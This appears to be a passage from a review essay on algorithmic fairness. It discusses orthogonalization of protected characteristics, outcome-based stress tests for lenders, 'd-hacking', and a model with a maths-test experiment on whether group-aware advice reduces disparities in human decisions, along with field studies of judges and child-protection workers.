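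Linear corrections can fail in models that predict probabilities. A logistic regression, for example, converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability using an S-shaped curve. Residualizing the inputs makes the sum uncorrelated with race, but the curve can reintroduce some correlation. Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, instead constrain the model's final predictions during training to be uncorrelated with the protected characteristics.

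Rügamer and colleagues tested the new method on embeddings of chest X-rays, predicting which patients had fluid around the lungs. Before any correction, the coefficient for age in a regression of the predictions on age, sex and race was 2.237. Residualizing reduced it to 0.453, and the new method reduced it to −0.011, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for Black patients went from −0.483 to −0.117 with residualizing and to −0.001 with the new method. On three standard datasets about income, banking and criminal justice, the new method lowered the share of correct predictions by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points. They warn that the predictions could still depend on the protected characteristics, because variables can be uncorrelated without being independent.

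In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) could predict a patient's sex from one set of chest X-ray embeddings with an AUC of 0.979. After they residualized the embeddings by age, sex and race, the AUC fell to 0.507, about the same as guessing. The average AUC across diagnoses fell by only 1.39% for these embeddings, and for another model on a second dataset it rose by 1.83%.

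However, Weber and colleagues used only linear models to look for remaining traces of sex, so a more flexible model might still have detected some. Their method also needs every new patient's age, sex and race. Hospitals usually have this information, but lenders are often not allowed to use it.

Both X-ray methods avoid Gillis's objections because they don't rely on a weight for race that could be unstable or wrong. But they remove actual differences between groups, which orthogonalization would keep. Isley and colleagues criticize this on theoretical grounds, arguing that if embeddings contained no information about gender, women would make up the same share of admitted students as of applicants, even if the women were better qualified on average.

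### Testing outcomes instead

Gillis concludes, as she had in *The Input Fallacy*, that the law should test a model's outcomes instead of examining its inputs. She and Spiess had sketched such a test in *Big Data and Discrimination*, modelled on bank stress tests, in which regulators check how banks would fare in a hypothetical recession. Before a lender uses a pricing model, the regulator would apply it to a fixed set of hypothetical applicants and compare the prices for different groups. Neither of Gillis's objections to orthogonalization applies to this test, because the regulator doesn't have to interpret any weights. The lender also wouldn't need to collect data on race, as long as the regulator's dataset included it.

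The regulator would still face a difficult choice of test population, because the same model could pass on one and fail on another. Gillis and Spiess applied a single model to simulated applicants from Boston's urban core and from more rural areas nearby. Its predicted risks differed considerably between racial groups in the city but were very similar outside it. The regulator must also decide which applicants are similar enough to compare. If it compares only people with the same income, credit score and job history, it will find smaller disparities than if it compares everyone. Gillis and Spiess regard this as a question of values that lawmakers should settle. Since the CFPB dropped disparate-impact liability in 2026, it is unclear what a federal regulator could do about a consumer lender that failed the test.

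Lenders might also learn to pass the test without treating people any better, so Gillis and Spiess suggested keeping the test data secret. Gillis revisited the problem with Emily Black and Zara Hall in *D-Hacking* (2024). The name alludes to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report one that happens to look significant. A lender that trains many models and picks the one with the smallest measured disparity can make the same mistake, even with good intentions.

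Suppose a lender trains 20 models, each with a true average gap of 1 percentage point, and measures each gap with an independent random error of about half a point. The lowest measured gap will be about 0.07 points on average. If the lender chose the model with that gap, it could honestly report almost no disparity, while its applicants would still face the 1-point gap. Testing the chosen model on new data would expose the error. Secret test data would help too, but only if the lender couldn't keep submitting models until one passed.

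## Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess on predictions that advise a person

A lender may use a model's prediction to price loans automatically, but in many other settings a loan officer, judge or doctor sees the prediction and then makes the decision. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) ask whether leaving group membership out of the prediction still reduces disparities in those settings. They show that it can increase them instead. If the person deciding overestimates the gap between two groups, a group-blind prediction may do nothing to correct that belief.

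The paper began as pure theory in 2021. Gillis and colleagues published a one-page abstract on page 890 of the proceedings of the 2022 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Seoul. They then added an experiment and presented the paper at the 2023 Summer Institute of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The programme, NBER's *SI 2023 Labor Studies* (2023), lists the Harvard economist Amanda Pallais as discussant. They had also presented versions at operations research and law and economics meetings.

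### How the person uses the advice

In the model, a decision-maker tries to predict a person's outcome as accurately as possible from the person's inputs and group. The group-blind prediction is the average outcome of past cases with the same inputs, and the group-aware prediction averages only those cases from the same group. The decision-maker starts with a belief about each group's average and combines it with the prediction by Bayes' rule, which gives the prediction more weight when it rests on more data.

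The simplest version compares two people with the same inputs, one from each group, and draws half of the past cases from each group. After group-aware advice, the expected conditional disparity in the person's decisions is

(σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²)

where

- δ is the gap between the groups' averages that the person believed in before seeing any advice
- Δ is the true gap
- σ² is the variance of outcomes within each group
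- τ² is the variance of the person's initial belief about each group's average, so a larger τ² means a less certain person
- n is the number of past cases.

The result is a weighted average of the believed gap and the true gap. The true gap gets more weight when there are more past cases or when the person is less certain.

Suppose a manager predicts candidates' scores on a job test. The manager expects an average of 55 in group 1 and 45 in group 0, but the true averages are 47 and 45, so δ is 10 and Δ is 2. Let σ² be 100 and τ² be 4. With 50 past cases, the manager's belief and the group-aware average get equal weight. The manager then predicts, on average, 51 for group 1, halfway between 55 and 47, and 45 for group 0. The disparity falls from 10 to 6. With 500 past cases, it falls to about 2.7.

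If the advice is group-blind, the manager sees an average of about 46 for both candidates, 4 points below the 50 the manager expected. This average does not show which group did worse than expected, so the manager lowers both guesses equally. With 50 past cases, both guesses fall by 2 points, to 53 and 43. With 500, they fall by 3.6 points. The disparity remains 10 points in both cases.

### Accuracy and disparity together

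The table compares these decisions with automatic ones. It measures accuracy by how much the expected squared error exceeds 100, the unavoidable error from variation within the groups.

| | Disparity, 50 cases | Added squared error, 50 cases | Disparity, 500 cases | Added squared error, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind prediction, automated | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Group-aware prediction, automated | 2 | 4.0 | 2 | 0.4 |
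| Manager without advice | 10 | 32.0 | 10 | 32.0 |
| Manager with group-blind advice | 10 | 20.5 | 10 | 16.3 |
| Manager with group-aware advice | 6 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

Under automation, the group-blind prediction always has the smaller disparity, but whether it is also more accurate depends on the amount of data. Pooling the groups makes each prediction wrong by half the true gap, which adds Δ²/4 to the squared error. Splitting them adds σ²/n, because each average uses half as many cases. The group-aware prediction is therefore more accurate only if Δ exceeds 2σ/√n, which is about 2.8 with 50 cases and 0.9 with 500. Since the true gap is 2, group information makes the automated predictions less accurate with 50 cases and more accurate with 500. With 500 cases, an employer that automates has to choose between the more accurate prediction and the one with zero disparity.

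An employer that leaves the decision to this manager doesn't face that choice, because group-aware advice reduces both the disparity and the error. It does so even with 50 cases, when the same information would make an automated prediction less accurate. From the formulas in the paper, group-aware advice makes the manager more accurate than group-blind advice whenever

(δ − Δ)² > 4σ²τ² / (4σ² + nτ²)

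The manager would have to misjudge the gap by more than about 1.6 points with 50 cases, or more than about 0.8 points with 500, and the manager's actual error is 8 points.

The effect of the advice also depends on the direction of the manager's mistake. If the manager had believed there was no gap, group-aware advice would have raised the disparity from 0 to 1 with 50 cases and to 1.8 with 500. It would also have made the manager more accurate, so the usual trade-off between accuracy and disparity would return. The smallest disparity in the table still comes from automating the group-blind prediction. Gillis and colleagues assume that a person makes the decision and don't consider whether a person should.

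### The general theorems

Group-blind advice leaves the disparity at exactly 10 only because the groups are the same size and the manager is equally unsure about both. If the manager were almost certain that group 1 averages 55 but had little idea about group 0, a pooled average of 46 from a very large sample would lead the manager to conclude that group 0 averages about 37, and the gap the manager believes in would grow to 18. If the manager were certain about group 0 and unsure about group 1, the same pooled average would correct the mistake completely.

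Two theorems that don't rely on the example's assumptions about beliefs together show that, for a sufficiently biased person and enough training data, group-aware advice leads to a smaller disparity and more accurate decisions than group-blind advice. With unlimited data, group-aware advice reveals each group's true average, while group-blind advice reveals only a combined average, which is compatible with any gap between the groups.

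The theorems keep the model's other assumptions. There are two groups, the inputs take a finite number of values, and outcomes are normally distributed around each group's average with the same known variance. Past and new cases come from the same population. The person wants accurate predictions, updates rationally and is open to changing their mind. The person also learns only from the prediction for the case at hand. This is a strong assumption for a loan officer who sees hundreds of scores, because an officer who compared many group-aware scores could learn the true gap faster than the formula implies.

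The result also depends heavily on the model's assumption that the person knows what the advice leaves out. Suppose the manager mistakes the pooled average of 46 for the average of the candidate's own group. With 50 cases, the two guesses become 50.5 and 45.5, a disparity of 5, which is lower than the 6 after group-aware advice. With 500 cases, the disparity is only 0.9. Group-blind advice therefore backfires when people know that a score ignores group membership and adjust for it themselves, but it may work as intended when they take the score at face value.

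### What this implies for orthogonalized scores

The model covers only group-blind and group-aware predictions, but it also bears on orthogonalization, which trains on group membership and then gives everyone the same value for it. In the simple example, an orthogonalized score is the average of the two groups' predictions, (47 + 45)/2 = 46. This equals the group-blind score, so it too would leave the manager's bias uncorrected. When inputs vary, the two scores can differ, but each is still the same for two people who differ only in group membership, so a loan officer can't learn from either score how large the gap between such people really is. This is an inference from the model, and nobody appears to have tested it.

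By the same reasoning, orthogonalization has one advantage over exclusion when the person using the score is unbiased. In the earlier example, the best prediction is 2X + 3G and the orthogonalized score is 1.5 + 2X. A person who knows that the groups differ by 3 at the same X can recover the best prediction by adding 1.5 for members of group 1 and subtracting 1.5 for everyone else. Making the same adjustment to the score that excludes G would partly count group membership twice, because X already acts as a proxy for G in that score. The squared error would then be 0.45 higher than that of the best prediction.

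### The maths-test experiment

Gillis and colleagues registered their experiment in November 2022. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each participant saw up to 12 profiles of people who had taken a six-question maths test for an earlier study, and guessed how well each person had done. Participants earned more money for more accurate guesses. The profiles listed gender, age and whether the person had a four-year college degree.

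Each participant also saw an average score of other test-takers, which stood in for the algorithm. The average covered all test-takers, those in the same age range as the person in the profile, or those who also had the same degree status. Each of these three averages either pooled men and women or covered only the gender of the person in the profile. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the six resulting conditions. They planned to recruit 1,250 participants, with 375 in each of the two conditions that matched on age range but not degree status, and 125 in each of the other four.

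In the main analysis, Gillis and colleagues weighted the profiles to match the population of test-takers. Participants who saw gender-blind averages guessed lower scores for women than for men, although the women had done better. Among participants who saw gender-aware averages, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

That result is about the average gap, whereas the model is about people who differ only in group membership. When the researchers balanced the profiles on age and education, gender-aware averages widened the absolute gap. Gillis and colleagues explain that participants had misunderstood how age and education relate to maths scores for each gender, and had not been rating women below men with similar profiles. For example, if women without degrees did better than men without degrees, a participant who expected the same of both would underestimate women on average,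 even while giving men and women with matching profiles the same rating.

Both results are compatible with the model, which implies that accurate group information will widen the disparity in the decisions of someone who wrongly believes there is no gap. But the experiment did not produce the case the theorems are about, in which a person overestimates the gap between otherwise identical people and group-aware advice shrinks it. It shows that group-aware advice can close an average gap that has another cause.

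The choice of weights also calls for some caution, because the public part of the registration describes balanced sets of profiles and doesn't mention weighting them to match the population, though some of the registration is not public. The registered main test was whether gender-aware averages raise guesses about women relative to men. This differs from testing whether they shrink the gap, since they could raise those guesses enough to reverse the gap in women's favour.

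The March 2023 version of the paper describes its results as preliminary, and Gillis still listed the paper as work in progress in a 2024 CV. Gillis's (2025) abstract for a talk at a Max Planck institute in Germany omits that caveat and presents the experiment as confirming that excluding protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness. The abstract also describes a broader model that includes the decision-maker's preferences as well as beliefs, but gives no new numbers.

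### Dislike, stubbornness and bad records

The argument assumes that the bias is a factual mistake. Suppose the manager knows that the true gap is 2 points but dislikes group 0 and marks its members down by another 8. The disparity is 10 points, as before, but group-aware advice can't reduce it, because the manager already knows the true gap.

A person may also be mistaken but too certain to learn. If τ² were 0.1 instead of 4, group-aware advice based on 500 cases would lower the disparity only from 10 to 8.4, and if τ² were zero, the advice would have no effect. In *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, Khan (2023) shows in a theoretical model that if human evaluators don't adjust their beliefs perfectly and immediately, even an unbiased prediction can amplify their bias.

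The third problem is biased data. Group-aware advice pulls the person towards the gap in the records, which may be larger than the real gap. If the past scores came from a test that was unfair to group 0 and showed a gap of 15 points, group-aware advice based on 50 cases would raise the manager's disparity from 10 to 12.5, while group-blind advice would leave it at 10. The risk is obvious in criminal justice, where arrest records partly reflect where the police look. An employer or court could expect group-aware advice to help only if it knew that its data were less biased than its staff.

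Even then, a lender that showed loan officers a score based on an applicant's race would risk a claim of disparate treatment. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not capture every reason to avoid using protected characteristics.

### How judges and caseworkers use algorithms

Most field research compares decisions made with an algorithm to decisions made without one, or to the algorithm's own recommendations. It doesn't vary whether the advice includes group membership, but it helps show how realistic the model's decision-maker is.

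In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence on judges and found that algorithmic advice has had modest effects at most. In the first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly, across race and gender, from those of judges who had not seen the recommendations. In one lab study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. If advice changes people's decisions this little, even highly accurate group-aware advice would correct only a small part of their bias.

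One result in the review fits the model better. Criminal risk tools leave out race, so their advice is group-blind in the model's sense. Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia and found that race predicted where judges departed from the algorithm's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect bias against another group. The pattern looks like the behaviour in the model, where a person adds their own view of the groups to a score that leaves group membership out. But race may also be correlated with facts that the judges knew and the researchers didn't.

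The model leaves out such private knowledge, which can make it useful to depart from the advice. A study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, which the review also covers, found that some judges made better decisions than the algorithm by overriding it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, which are weak predictors of misconduct. Advice designed only to correct bias could discourage useful overrides along with unhelpful ones.

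In child protection, people seem to have reduced disparities that an algorithm would have produced. Cheng and colleagues studied workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), the gap between Black and white children in the share of reports selected was 9%, and it would have been 20% if the workers had followed the algorithm alone. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess's model starts from a person who exaggerates group differences, which may be wrong for these workers.

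*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection workers made decisions with or without an algorithm's support. In most cases, the researchers could rule out that the algorithm had worsened disparities in children's health by ethnicity, gender or socioeconomic status. They also examined race, but their summary does not include it in this finding. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarizes research showing that hiring managers' discretion can either counteract or reinforce an algorithm's bias.
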